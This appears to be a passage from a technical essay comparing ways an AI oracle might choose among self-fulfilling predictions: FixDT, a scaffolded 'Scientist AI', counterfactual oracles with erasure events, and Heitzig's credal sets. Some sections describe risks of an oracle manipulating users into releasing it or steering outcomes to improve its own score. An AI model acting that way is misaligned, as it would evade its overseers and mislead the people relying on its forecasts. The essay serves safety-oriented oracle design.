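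This reply works for beliefs but not for announcements, because an oracle can say 1 while expecting 0.95. An oracle that chooses by consequences therefore needs a separate commitment to honesty. A preference for accurate forecasts wouldn't be enough. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) shows this for a forecaster who advises a central bank. In a simplified version of its model, inflation will be 4 percent if the bank does nothing, and the bank's target is 2. The bank will either ignore the forecast or lower inflation by twice the gap between the forecast and the target, with equal probability. A forecast of 3 is correct on average, since inflation will be either 4 or 2, and its mean squared error is 1. A forecast of 2.8 leads to inflation of 4 or 2.4, which averages 3.2, so the forecast is biased, but its mean squared error is only 0.8. The error is smaller because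 the bank responds less to a forecast nearer the target, which makes inflation less uncertain.

Abram Demski presents the idea as a decision theory called FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory. The agent begins with a function b, which takes each probability distribution it might believe to the distribution that it thinks would then be true. For an oracle, b is its estimate of the reaction function. FixDT imposes two constraints on the distribution p that the agent adopts:

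- The epistemic constraint: p must be a fixed point, so that b(p) = p.
- The instrumental constraint: among the fixed points, p must have the highest expected utility.

The epistemic constraint takes priority, so no benefit, however large, can justify an incorrect prediction. It would stop the founder's oracle from announcing 1.

Which fixed point is best depends on whose gains and losses count. Suppose that investors would put in 1 million dollars after an announcement of 0.1, 18 million after 0.8 and 26 million after 0.9, and that all the money is spent whether or not the startup succeeds. The founder still prefers 0.9. If the oracle instead maximises the expected value of the startup minus the money spent on it, the choice depends on how much a success is worth. The table gives the net results in millions of dollars.

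| Announcement | Investment | Success worth 20 | Success worth 30 | Success worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 18 | −2 | 6 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 26 | −8 | 1 | 64 |

The best announcement changes from 0.1 to 0.8 when a success is worth about 24 million dollars, and from 0.8 to 0.9 at 80 million. Choosing by consequences can therefore lead to any of the three announcements, including the unstable one.

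### Which fixed points an agent can learn

FixDT makes no basic distinction between predictions and actions. For example, a robot's motor could turn on whenever the robot is confident enough that it will, so the robot would control the motor by choosing what to believe about it. But the robot would first have to learn that the motor responds to its beliefs. Demski doubts that an agent can learn this in general, because it never sees what would have happened at the fixed points it did not choose.

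Suppose the founder's oracle gives equal weight to two hypotheses about how the chance of success depends on the announcement p. One is the true function f, and the other is 0.5p + 0.05, which is halfway between p and 0.1. The average of the two has only one fixed point, 0.1. At 0.8, for example, it gives (0.8 + 0.45)/2 = 0.625. The oracle therefore announces 0.1. Both hypotheses predict a 10 percent success rate after that announcement, and the startups succeed at that rate. However many founders the oracle advises, it will find no evidence against the false hypothesis and never learn that it could have announced 0.9.

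Demski's partial remedy is to settle for attractive (stable) fixed points. If the oracle announces 0.88, the founder's chance is about 0.883, so a hypothesis that would have raised the forecast towards 0.9 gains credibility. Errors grow near 0.8, so a hypothesis that would have lowered a forecast of 0.81 towards 0.8 loses credibility, even though 0.8 is also a fixed point.

Demski finds this limit disappointing because the stable fixed points may be terrible and the unstable ones excellent. If a success is worth 30 million dollars, the best announcement is 0.8, which ordinary learning cannot find. An oracle that already knows f, as the founder's does, can find it. The restriction to stable points comes from what agents can learn, so it gives no reason to think those points are better.

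A forecaster who cares about consequences has a practical reason to keep the epistemic constraint, because readers have nothing to correct in a forecast that comes true. Demski imagines a news network that reports on failing banks and, whenever several reports would be accurate, chooses the one that leads to the fewest bank runs. Each week there are about 5 percent more runs than it forecast, so its honest reporters keep revising their forecasts upwards, and the runs increase. To make a good outcome learnable, executives ask them to cut every forecast by 10 percent. The published numbers then no longer match the reporters' actual probabilities, and viewers who notice the cut can add it back.

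### Bob's leap

Philosophers have discussed a similar choice in which the prediction has no audience. In a 2013 case from Hilary Greaves, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, trying to find the courage to jump. Confidence helps him, and if he believes with probability x that he will make it, his chance of making it is x. The reaction function is f(x) = x, so every belief from 0 to 1 is correct if Bob holds it. Greaves asked which belief would be rational for Bob if he cared only about the truth.

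The evidence doesn't favor any of them, as Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, points out. Many philosophers instead appeal to accuracy, often measured by the Brier score, which here is minus the squared difference between the belief and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Marxen lists Greaves, Michael Caie and James Joyce among those sympathetic to judging a belief by how accurate it would be if the person adopted it. For Bob, the expected score of adopting x is

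−x(1 − x)² − (1 − x)x² = −x(1 − x).

This is −0.25 at one half and 0 at both ends. By this measure, Bob should be certain either that he will make it or that he will fall, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Greaves also considered a theory in which a person works out expected accuracy from their present beliefs, adjusts those beliefs and repeats until they stop changing. Every belief is a stopping point for Bob, so this theory permits them all.

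Counting a belief's influence on its own accuracy causes problems in other cases. In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can see a child in front of her. Five more children will certainly come out to play if she is certain that the first child isn't there, and otherwise each will toss a coin to decide. If Emily believes the first child is there, she scores 0 for that child and −0.25 for each of the others, an average of about −0.21. If she is certain the child isn't there, she is completely wrong about that child but predicts the other five perfectly, and her average improves to −0.17. Caie found that judging beliefs this way can also favor breaking the laws of probability. If a sentence is true only when a person's confidence in it is below one half, the most accurate beliefs give the sentence a probability of one half and its negation a probability of 1.

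FixDT's epistemic constraint rules out both results, because Emily's denial remains false after she adopts it and Caie's probabilities add up to more than 1. But it leaves Bob's choice completely open.

Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein argued in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017) that beliefs and acts call for different standards, because a belief should fit the world, whereas an act should make the world fit what someone wants. They would therefore have people use their current probabilities to assess possible beliefs, without counting the effects of adopting those beliefs. If Bob is now 70 percent confident, 70 percent has the best expected score, and if he is 20 percent confident, 20 percent does. This standard supports keeping his current confidence, but does not determine what his initial confidence should have been.

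Marxen objects that it is odd to pursue accuracy while ignoring one's own influence on it. A trader who wants valuable cars would be foolish to ignore how buying a car changes its price. But Marxen doesn't recommend counting the influence either. In Marxen's example, Sony has a preparatory task to do before a course, and if he becomes very pessimistic he won't do it and will probably fail. His record gives him an even chance of failing, yet being certain he will fail would have the better expected score, because it would almost guarantee that he was right. Marxen concludes that rational belief doesn't aim at acquiring accuracy. Richard Pettigrew trusts the accuracy theory over people's intuitions in such cases, on the grounds that beliefs seldom influence what they are about.

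Under maximum entropy selection, Bob should be 50 percent confident, which gives him an even chance of falling. Under minimum cross-entropy selection, he should keep his prior confidence, since every confidence level is a fixed point and his prior is at zero distance from itself. In this case, minimum cross-entropy gives the same result as Konek and Levinstein's standard.

Reaber considers two rules for such cases. One selects the fixed point closest to one half, which is maximum entropy selection for a yes-or-no question. The other selects the fixed point farthest from one half, which expected accuracy favors. Reaber doubts that rationality requires either rule. Both can leave ties, and both conflict with learning from experience. Someone who has always ended up at the fixed point farthest from one half should expect to end up there again, and it is hard to see why that expectation should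 become irrational when it comes true.

If neither evidence nor accuracy settles what Bob should believe, a rule for choosing needs some other support, and survival is a better reason than high entropy. Many philosophers would reply that beliefs must respond to evidence and that wanting to survive isn't evidence. Reaber questions what a ban on choosing beliefs for such reasons would protect, because Bob's confidence would be accurate. The ban has even less force against an oracle's announcement, which is an act on any view. Under Konek and Levinstein's distinction between beliefs and acts, the oracle could estimate f from evidence alone and still choose its announcement by the consequences.

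### Putting the choice outside the predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Scientist AI" that divides the work in a similar way. A predictor estimates probabilities, and separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data, without rewarding it for the effects of its published answers. They may later add any effects they observe to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

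The predictor can still estimate what its answers would cause. Its prediction for a question y in a context x, once somebody publishes the number q as the answer, is

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the predictor, Q̃ is the published answer and "do" means that someone sets this answer, so that its value carries no extra evidence about the past. The scaffold should publish a q equal to this prediction. For the founder, this is the condition f(q) = q. If no number satisfies it, the scaffold can publish one that comes close.

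If several numbers satisfy the fixed-point condition, Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose by "explicit, audited criteria". They would accept a measure of how closely an answer satisfies the condition, the predictor's results on fixed data or standard tests, or the predictor's own estimates of harm. The harm estimates are the most useful for choosing among exact fixed points, because these all satisfy the condition equally well and tests of the predictor do not rank answers that the predictor rates as equally correct. The requirement allows other criteria, so a scaffold that followed a published entropy rule might also pass an audit.

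The predictor itself should have no preference among solutions. Bengio and colleagues want training to treat futures alike if they share a past and were equally probable under the prior, and they apply this to different solutions of the fixed-point condition. If training favored one of several equally probable solutions because of its consequences, it would give the predictor a goal. If the scaffold makes the choice instead, auditors can read the criterion in its code rather than having to infer it from a neural network's behavior.

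In the bank-run example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the harm to avoid is a run, the scaffold would publish 0.1. A separate guardrail then compares the log odds of a run with and without a published forecast. If the chance of a run without a forecast is also 0.1, publishing 0.1 adds nothing to the log odds, while 0.6 would add 2.6 and 0.9 would add 4.4. If the limit is 1, the newspaper could print 0.1. But if the chance without a forecast were only 0.02, even 0.1 would add about 1.7, which is over the limit, so the newspaper would print no forecast.

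### Whose values?

The main objection to choosing by consequences is that somebody must decide which consequences are good. An oracle with the wrong values could be perfectly accurate and still do serious harm, and its record of correct forecasts would not reveal the problem. Valuing accuracy alone also carries a risk, because, as Heitzig notes, a predictor scored on actual outcomes could in principle choose among self-fulfilling answers to improve its own score. Whoever sets the values also gains power. In the founder's case, raising the assumed value of a success from $20 million to $30 million would bring her company $17 million more in investment.

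Bengio and colleagues reduce the difficulty by asking designers only to name a harmful event to avoid. They admit that finding a definition of harm that withstands strong optimisation would arguably mean solving the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. But they think the definition need not be perfect, and in their design it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not what the predictor learns.

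A short list of harms is easier to agree on than a complete ranking of outcomes, but it settles fewer cases. It would probably rule out a forecast that makes a bank run six times as likely. It wouldn't help the oracle choose between 1 million and 26 million dollars for the founder, since neither is a catastrophe, so the scaffold would still need another way to choose. The scaffold could remove any answers that exceed the limit on harm, then use an entropy rule to choose among the rest.

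Defenders of choosing by consequences reply that every other rule has consequences too. Maximum entropy selection gives the founder a chance of 0.8, and minimum cross-entropy selection, with the baseline as prior, gives her 0.1. Designers who know this and adopt either rule are still choosing her chance, but without asking whether it is a good one. For the same reason, the king's adviser who always says one half can't claim to be neutral about what happens to the prisoners.

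The reply is right about responsibility, but it does not show that an oracle should weigh outcomes in each case. A fixed rule also limits what an oracle can do with mistaken values. If a designer wrongly came to want the founder's company to fail, an oracle choosing by consequences would announce 0.1, while one following maximum entropy would still announce 0.8. Designers could therefore have good consequentialist reasons to adopt a rule that ignores consequences in individual cases, provided they first examined what it would do in cases like the adviser's.

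## The case for declining to choose

Every approach so far has the oracle report one of several correct numbers, but it could instead stay silent. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the scaffold can release the symbol "noprediction" instead of a probability, although they warn that their analysis assumes silence is the cautious option, which it may not be. An oracle that always stayed silent would also be useless. Two other proposals let the oracle answer. One changes the question so that it has a single correct answer, and the other has the oracle report a set of probabilities.

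### Predicting a world where nobody reads the answer

The founder's oracle has three correct answers because its answer affects what happens. If she instead asked for her chance of success given that nobody ever reads the answer, the only correct answer would be her baseline of 0.4. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to train an oracle to answer questions of this kind. For each question, a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people do, and the oracle receives no reward. Occasionally the system hides the answer (an "erasure event"), and an automated program waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

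Let E be the erasure event, o the oracle's answer, F the quantity it predicts and S a proper scoring rule. If erasures have probability ε, the expected reward is

ε E[S(F, o) | E].

When E happens, nobody reads o, so F does not depend on o and the scoring rule works as intended. The best answer is the expected value of F given E, whatever the size of ε. For the founder, F is 1 if the startup succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the best answer is 0.4.

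Armstrong and O'Rourke mainly wanted to prevent manipulation. They assumed that a very intelligent oracle would know a message that would persuade its users to release it. Under this scheme, the oracle gets no reward when people read its answers, so it gains nothing by sending the message and has no incentive to prefer one self-fulfilling prediction to another.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the oracle's forecast, a company's profit was a fixed number between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the profit was 70 percent of that number plus 60 percent of the forecast. A small neural network learned from the hidden forecasts alone, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 10 gets a forecast of 10, and if that forecast is published, it earns 7 + 6 = 13. The self-fulfilling forecast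 would have been 17.5. The published forecasts would still rank the companies correctly, because each company earns 30 percent more than its forecast. Counterfactual answers are therefore most useful where the best answer stays the same when people read it, a property that Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving".

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the training method in its title. The oracle learns from ordinary examples, but only those that the random draw has kept hidden. Training on old records would take less effort, but Rubi and Johannes note that it leaves unclear how the oracle will treat questions whose outcomes its answer can affect.

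Random erasure is slow and leaves some people without answers. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one founder in a hundred, and only after the years it takes to see whether her startup succeeds. A founder who gets no answer will also be tempted to rephrase the question and ask again. If she does, the outcome will reflect an answer that people read, which contaminates the training example. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design that hides no real answers, because the erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. The oracle then relies on that model to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

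The random draw also helps anyone who needs the baseline as a prior. If investors know that a lottery produced the blank, they can't infer anything about the company from it, as they could from a refusal to answer.

A counterfactual question is right for someone who wants a warning. A bank that asks what will go wrong next year hopes to prevent whatever the answer describes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* calls such predictions self-negating prophecies. A forecast that stayed correct after the bank read it would list only the dangers that the bank would suffer despite the warning.

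The founder's investors want to know what will happen, not what would have happened if nobody had read the prediction. Heitzig objects that the answer assumes nobody reads it, and the investors knew when they asked that they would. The answer therefore describes a situation they are not in, and which may be very different from theirs. *Predicting perverse donors* points out that the intuition that outcomes should be similar with and without a prediction assumes that the prediction does not change behavior much. If the investors take 0.4 as a forecast, the founder's chance falls to 0.31.

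Heitzig questions whether the answer is useful, not whether it is true. Even after everyone has read it, the chance would still have been 0.4 if nobody had. Investors who understood this and knew the reaction function could work out which predictions are self-fulfilling, but they would find three and have to choose among them.

Several counterfactual oracles can also bring the fixed points back. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask one about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody would read its own answer, but knows that people will read the other's. Suppose two such oracles advise the founder's investors. If they announce p and r, each is correct about the world in which investors see only the other's answer when

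p = f(r) and r = f(p).

For the founder, p and r must be equal. If p were smaller than r, then f(p), which equals r, would be smaller than f(r), which equals p, because f is strictly increasing. This is a contradiction, and the same argument rules out p being larger than r. The oracles can therefore settle only on 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. If one starts at 0.4, the other answers 0.31, the first revises to 0.23, and they end up at 0.1. If f is decreasing instead, the two may settle on different numbers. For example, with f(p) = 1 − p, one could announce 0.3 and the other 0.7.

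For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer has been erased. The useful prediction is about a world in which nobody reads either answer, so the system must hide both at once. Competing companies would have to coordinate their erasures.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, propose another kind of counterfactual question, in which people do read the answer. They would ask how probable the event would be if the system output q, for many values of q. Each question has one correct answer, f(q), so the system can learn the reaction function without preferring any q. Somebody must still decide which q to publish. In a footnote, they suggest ignoring the consequences, for example by "picking one which commits the least about the future". If entropy measures commitment, this is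 maximum entropy selection, and the system would tell the founder 0.8. But they neither define commitment nor argue for the rule.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice but not its influence, because people consult an oracle so that its answer can affect what they do. The worry is that a capable system could learn to influence outcomes through whatever leads the oracle to announce one self-fulfilling prediction over another. For example, a slight preference for predictable worlds would lead the founder's oracle to announce 0.1 or 0.9 and never 0.8, and its forecasts would all still be accurate.

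Heitzig's oracle reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one probability. Write f(C) for the founder's chance after the oracle announces the set C. If C contains a single number, this is the reaction function from before, and the reaction to the empty set, f(∅), is the baseline. For larger sets, Heitzig assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chance towards 0.4:

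f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where m is the midpoint and w the width of the range that C covers.

Heitzig shows that requiring the resulting probability to belong to the set, so that f(C) ∈ C, is too weak a test. The whole range from 0 to 1 always passes. {0.1} and {0.9} also pass, but they have no members in common, so there is no single smallest set that passes, and the oracle would again have to choose.

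The test also doesn't account for what readers may do with the set. The range from 0.3 to 0.5 passes, because announcing it leads to a chance of 0.32. But the oracle has reported 0.3 as a possible value, so a reader is entitled to adopt it. If everyone acted on 0.3, the chance would be 0.22, which is outside the range.

Heitzig therefore requires strong self-consistency:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here C′ stands for any way of narrowing the answer. Every narrowing must lead to a probability in the set, so none can prove the answer wrong. Every probability in the set must also result from some narrowing, so the oracle cannot include values that would never occur. The empty set counts as a narrowing and amounts to ignoring the answer, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline. The set {0.1} fails, although 0.1 is self-fulfilling, because it leaves out the baseline, 0.4.

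### The least self-consistent set

Define an operator F that collects the reactions to every subset of C:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The strongly self-consistent sets are the fixed points of F. The operator is monotone: enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because a larger set has all the old subsets and some new ones. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone operator on a complete lattice has a least fixed point. Sets ordered by inclusion form such a lattice, because any collection of them has an intersection and a union.

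The proof is short. Call a set safe if F(C) ⊆ C, so that no reading of it leads outside it. The range from 0 to 1 is safe. Let K be the intersection of all the safe sets. For any safe set C,

F(K) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C.

Since F(K) lies inside every safe set, it lies inside their intersection, K. So K is safe. Applying F again gives F(F(K)) ⊆ F(K), so F(K) is safe too and must contain K. Therefore F(K) = K. Every other fixed point is also safe and so contains K, which makes K the least fixed point.

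Unlike the 1954 proofs, this argument does not need continuity. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning becomes 0.9 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other forecast. No single forecast is correct, but if the baseline is 0.6 and voters react to the midpoint of a range, the smallest self-consistent set is {0.2, 0.6, 0.9}. The chance is 0.6 if voters ignore the answer, and 0.2 or 0.9 if they read it in any other way.

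We find the founder's set by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first step gives {0.4}. The second adds 0.31, the reaction to 0.4. The third adds 0.23, the reaction to 0.31, and 0.27, the reaction to the pair {0.31, 0.4}. The values approach 0.1 but don't reach it in finitely many steps, so Heitzig allows only closed sets, which include their limits.

The resulting set, which Heitzig calculated on a grid, consists of the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and isolated points up to 0.40. It contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the baseline is below the threshold at 0.8 and the process never crosses that threshold. The gaps are not artifacts of the grid. For example, nothing lies between 0.31 and 0.40 because announcing 0.4 alone leads to 0.31 and announcing any other nonempty subset leads to a lower value.

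Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling number. Starting from {0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9}, the same process produces the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

A set with gaps is awkward to report, so another version allows only intervals. Heitzig proves a simple result for this version under two conditions:

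- For single numbers, f is continuous and never decreases.
- The reaction to a set lies between the lowest and highest reactions to its individual members.

The least self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline a to p\*, the stable fixed point that repeated re-prediction reaches from a:

[min(a, p\*), max(a, p\*)].

An oracle can find it by following the sequence 0.4, 0.31, 0.23 and so on, without considering any sets.

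The gaps in the founder's set must come from allowing sets that have gaps, because the second condition holds for every announcement between 0.1 and 0.4. Heitzig instead attributes them to a failure of that condition. The least interval for the founder is therefore 0.10 to 0.40, even though her reaction function does not meet the theorem's conditions everywhere. The second condition fails near certainty, where announcing the range from 0.95 to 1 leads to 0.927, although 0.95 alone would lead to 0.933 and 1 alone to 0.950.

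| Version | Founder's answer | Self-fulfilling numbers included | Her chance if the oracle announces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least closed set | 0.10 to 0.26, with isolated points up to 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Least interval | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Even-handed set | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.41 |

The even-handed set changes the founder's chance by less than one percentage point, far less than any self-fulfilling number does. Anyone who wants the oracle to have as little influence as possible has a good reason to prefer this set. But this result depends on Heitzig's assumption about how people react to ranges. If investors acted on the top of the range, the founder's chance would be 0.9. The two least answers are less neutral, since they cut her chance almost in half.

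### Sets for beliefs that undermine themselves

Philosophers have used sets of probabilities for the opposite problem, in which no single probability is stable. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) considers a sentence π that says its own probability is not greater than 1/2. Anyone who gives π a probability of 1/2 or less makes it true, so they should give it 1, while anyone who gives it more than 1/2 makes it false, so they should give it 0. The reaction function jumps from 1 to 0 just above 1/2 and has no fixed point.

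Campbell Moore (2018), in *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, recommends imprecise probabilities to people who would want to change any belief they adopted. The earlier *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) used a fixed-point construction in which some sentences about their own probabilities have only a range of values. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) applies a similar account of truth to beliefs to find indeterminate beliefs that don't undermine themselves. The set {0, 1} illustrates this for π. A belief of 0 leads to 1 and a belief of 1 leads to 0, so the set as a whole stays the same.

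This reason for using a set does not apply to the founder, whose oracle has three single numbers that are self-fulfilling. Her case is closer to the sentence "This sentence has a probability greater than 1/2," for which 0 and 1 are both self-fulfilling. In Saul Kripke's theory of truth, the least fixed point gives no truth value to "This sentence is true," because nothing outside the sentence settles whether it is true. Heitzig's least set is loosely similar, except that the baseline provides an outside starting point.

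Fixed points of sets also arise when a learning system repeatedly revises a credal set. Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, prove that revision leaves at least one credal set unchanged if the space of outcomes is compact, as any finite list is, and revision is continuous, so that small changes to a set lead only to small changes in its revision. Their counterexample shows that a fixed point may not exist without continuity. With a step size of 0.1, an interval moves up if its upper end is below 0.9 and down otherwise, so no interval stays where it is. This revision is not monotone either, since the interval from 0.5 to 0.85 lies inside the one from 0.5 to 0.95, but they move to 0.6–0.95 and 0.4–0.85, neither of which contains the other.

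The theorem of Caprio and colleagues does not determine which set to report. If the founder's oracle revises an interval by applying f to every number in it, the interval stays the same exactly when both its ends are fixed points, because f is continuous and increasing. This gives six candidates instead of three: the single numbers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the ranges 0.1–0.8, 0.1–0.9 and 0.8–0.9. None of the six lies inside all the others, so none is the least fixed point. If the empty set were allowed, it would be the least. Heitzig's operator has a useful least fixed point only because it includes the baseline in every answer, so the baseline in effect determines which set is selected.

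### The price of a set

Including the baseline can make an answer less precise even when there is only one self-fulfilling forecast. In the election example, where the chance of winning is 0.36 + 0.4p, that forecast is 0.6. If the baseline is 0.5 and the theorem's conditions hold, Heitzig's interval is 0.5 to 0.6. But the chance will be below 0.56 only if voters ignore the answer, so most of the interval applies only when nobody uses it. If the baseline is itself a fixed point, the set contains only that number. In the bank-run example, if the chance without a forecast is 0.1, the least set is {0.1}, the same prediction that minimum cross-entropy selects.

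The least interval also depends on which side of the unstable threshold the baseline lies. A founder's baseline of 0.79 would give an interval of 0.10 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 would give 0.81 to 0.90. An error of two percentage points could therefore leave out either the risk of almost certain failure, at 0.10, or the best self-fulfilling outcome, at 0.90. The even-handed set avoids this problem, but its range of 0.10 to 0.90 gives investors little help in deciding whether to fund the company.

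Sets also require more information. An entropy rule requires information about how people would react to single numbers, while Heitzig's general method also requires their reactions to sets. If endpoints have two decimal places, there are 101 single numbers but 5,151 intervals, and the oracle gets outcome data only for the answer it announces. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the other reactions. However, an ordinary proper scoring rule would be enough to train a network to estimate them, because the network would predict one probability for each hypothetical report. A separate search would then find the set.

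Designers also have to choose between the least set and the even-handed set, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision", and decide whether to allow gaps. Carr (2019) similarly argues that imprecise beliefs in general face the same worries about arbitrariness that motivated them. Someone who thinks it arbitrary to tell the founder 0.1 instead of 0.9 now has to decide between 0.10–0.40 and 0.10–0.90.

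Heitzig replies that designers make this decision in advance, so the oracle has nothing to choose. That answers the worry about a lever, but designers can also adopt maximum entropy selection in advance, and it too leaves the oracle no choice except in a tie. The lever argument is therefore an objection to letting an oracle pick a prediction at its own discretion, but not to every rule that picks one.

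Reporting the even-handed set still has an advantage over these rules, because it shows readers that several outcomes are possible without endorsing any of them. The founder's investors would still have to decide how much to invest. If they all came to expect 0.9, perhaps because the founder was persuasive, 0.9 would come true.

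## Whether the arguments for maximum entropy survive when the constraint is self-consistency

A founder who needs a single number has little use for a range, and maximum entropy selection would give her 0.8. The arguments for that choice come from problems in which the forecast doesn't affect the outcome and the permitted answers form a continuous set. Her fixed points are three separate numbers, and the oracle's announcement determines which one comes true. Each difference is a separate problem for those arguments.

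### Gaps between the fixed points

Suppose for the moment that the announcement has no influence. Nature sets the founder's chance at 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, and a forecaster who doesn't know which announces r. If the chance is q, the expected log loss is

L(q, r) = −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r).

For any given r, L is linear in q with slope log((1 − r)/r), so the largest loss occurs at q = 0.1 or q = 0.9. When r is 0.5, the slope is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, whichever number Nature picks. For any other r, the loss is above 0.693 at q = 0.5 and higher at one end. The forecaster with the smallest worst-case loss therefore announces 0.5, which is not a fixed point.

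| Announcement | Loss if the chance is 0.1 | Loss if it is 0.8 | Loss if it is 0.9 | Largest loss | Loss when investors react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.863 | 2.083 | 2.083 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 1.471 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 1.471 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 2.083 | 0.545 | 0.325 | 2.083 | 0.325 |

This is consistent with the theorem of Grünwald and Dawid, which links maximum entropy to the smallest worst-case loss when the permitted set is closed and convex. The smallest convex set containing the founder's fixed points is the range from 0.1 to 0.9, where entropy is highest at 0.5. Because the loss is linear in q, filling in the gaps between fixed points does not increase the worst-case loss. The minimax argument therefore supports the point of highest entropy in the filled-in range, which can easily lie between fixed points.

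Allowing only correct announcements does not rescue the rule. Doyle originally restricted the player to permitted distributions, but dropped the restriction in an addendum two days later, after a conversation with Roger Rosenkrantz. With the restriction, the founder's best number is 0.8, because its largest loss is 1.471 and the other two have 2.083. Maximum entropy also selects 0.8, but this agreement is a coincidence. Doyle was right to doubt that the two criteria agree for all sets. If the fixed points were 0.4, 0.65 and 0.95, 0.4 would have the highest entropy but a largest loss of 0.896, compared with 0.802 for 0.65.

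Doyle also wondered whether it would help to draw the announcement at random. It wouldn't in a convex set, where announcing the average does at least as well, but it would in the founder's case. An oracle that announced 0.1 with probability 0.39 and 0.8 with probability 0.61 would have an expected loss of 1.028 whatever Nature did, well below the worst-case loss of 1.471 from always announcing 0.8.

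Topsøe's lemma requires only a permitted distribution whose expected loss is the same against every permitted distribution, so it can apply even when the set of permitted distributions isn't convex. When a yes-or-no question has several fixed points, only 1/2 can meet this condition. The lemma therefore covers the program that returns a reflective oracle's answer, which has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1, but it doesn't cover the founder example.

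Shore and Johnson's first two axioms can also conflict. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) lists them as a unique result and indifference to the order of the outcomes. If the only fixed points are 0.1 and 0.9, and the prior is one half, no rule can satisfy both. Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" exchanges 0.1 and 0.9 but leaves the problem unchanged, so the selected number should stay the same, and neither of them does. In the filled-in range, 0.5 would satisfy both axioms. An uneven prior removes the symmetry, but some prior will still be equally close to both fixed points.

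System independence is less of a problem. If two founders have separate investors, who each read only the forecast for their own founder, there are nine pairs of fixed points, and the entropy of each pair is the sum of its two entropies. The rule selects 0.8 for each founder whether the oracle considers them together or separately, as the axiom requires.

Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, disputes the axiomatic argument even for ordinary constraints. Uffink finds that the proofs of uniqueness either contain errors or assume too much, and that a whole family of measures satisfies the reasonable part of the axioms. These are the Rényi entropies,

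H_α(p) = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α),

which approach the usual entropy as α approaches 1. The dispute makes no difference to the founder, because on a yes-or-no question every Rényi entropy with positive α is highest at one half and falls steadily on either side. It can matter with three outcomes. Suppose an election forecast has two fixed points, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The usual entropy is higher for the first, at 0.950 against 0.943, but the Rényi entropy with α = 2 is higher for the second, at 0.868 against 0.821.

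*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) attributes the special status of the usual entropy to a strong form of system independence, which strongly correlated systems often violate, and recommends a more general family of entropies for those systems. In *Entropic Inference* (2012), the physicist Ariel Caticha defends an independence requirement on the practical ground that scientists who could not leave unrelated systems out of an analysis would have to understand the whole universe to study any part of it. This is a good reason to prefer the usual entropy for inference in general, but it does not fill the gaps.

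### When the outcome follows the announcement

In Grünwald and Dawid's game, Nature and the forecaster move at the same time, and Nature "takes no account of the action chosen", whereas the founder's investors respond to the forecast. If the oracle announces a fixed point p, the chance of success is p, so the expected log loss L(p, p) is the entropy H(p). The highest-entropy answer of the founder's three correct ones therefore has the worst expected score (last column of the table).

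The minimax argument for maximum entropy reverses when an oracle chooses among self-fulfilling predictions. In the original game, Nature makes the forecaster's loss large by picking a high-entropy distribution, which is hard to predict even for someone who knows it. The forecaster announces the same distribution only because matching it limits the loss. An oracle that announces a fixed point makes both choices, because publishing the prediction also determines the distribution. If it chose the fixed point with the highest entropy, it would be choosing the one that makes its own loss largest.

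The formulas show the change. When Nature chooses q from a closed convex set without regard to the announcement r,

min over r of the max over q of L(q, r) = max over q of H(q).

When the announcement settles the outcome and has to be correct, the smallest possible loss is

min over fixed points p of L(p, p) = min over fixed points p of H(p).

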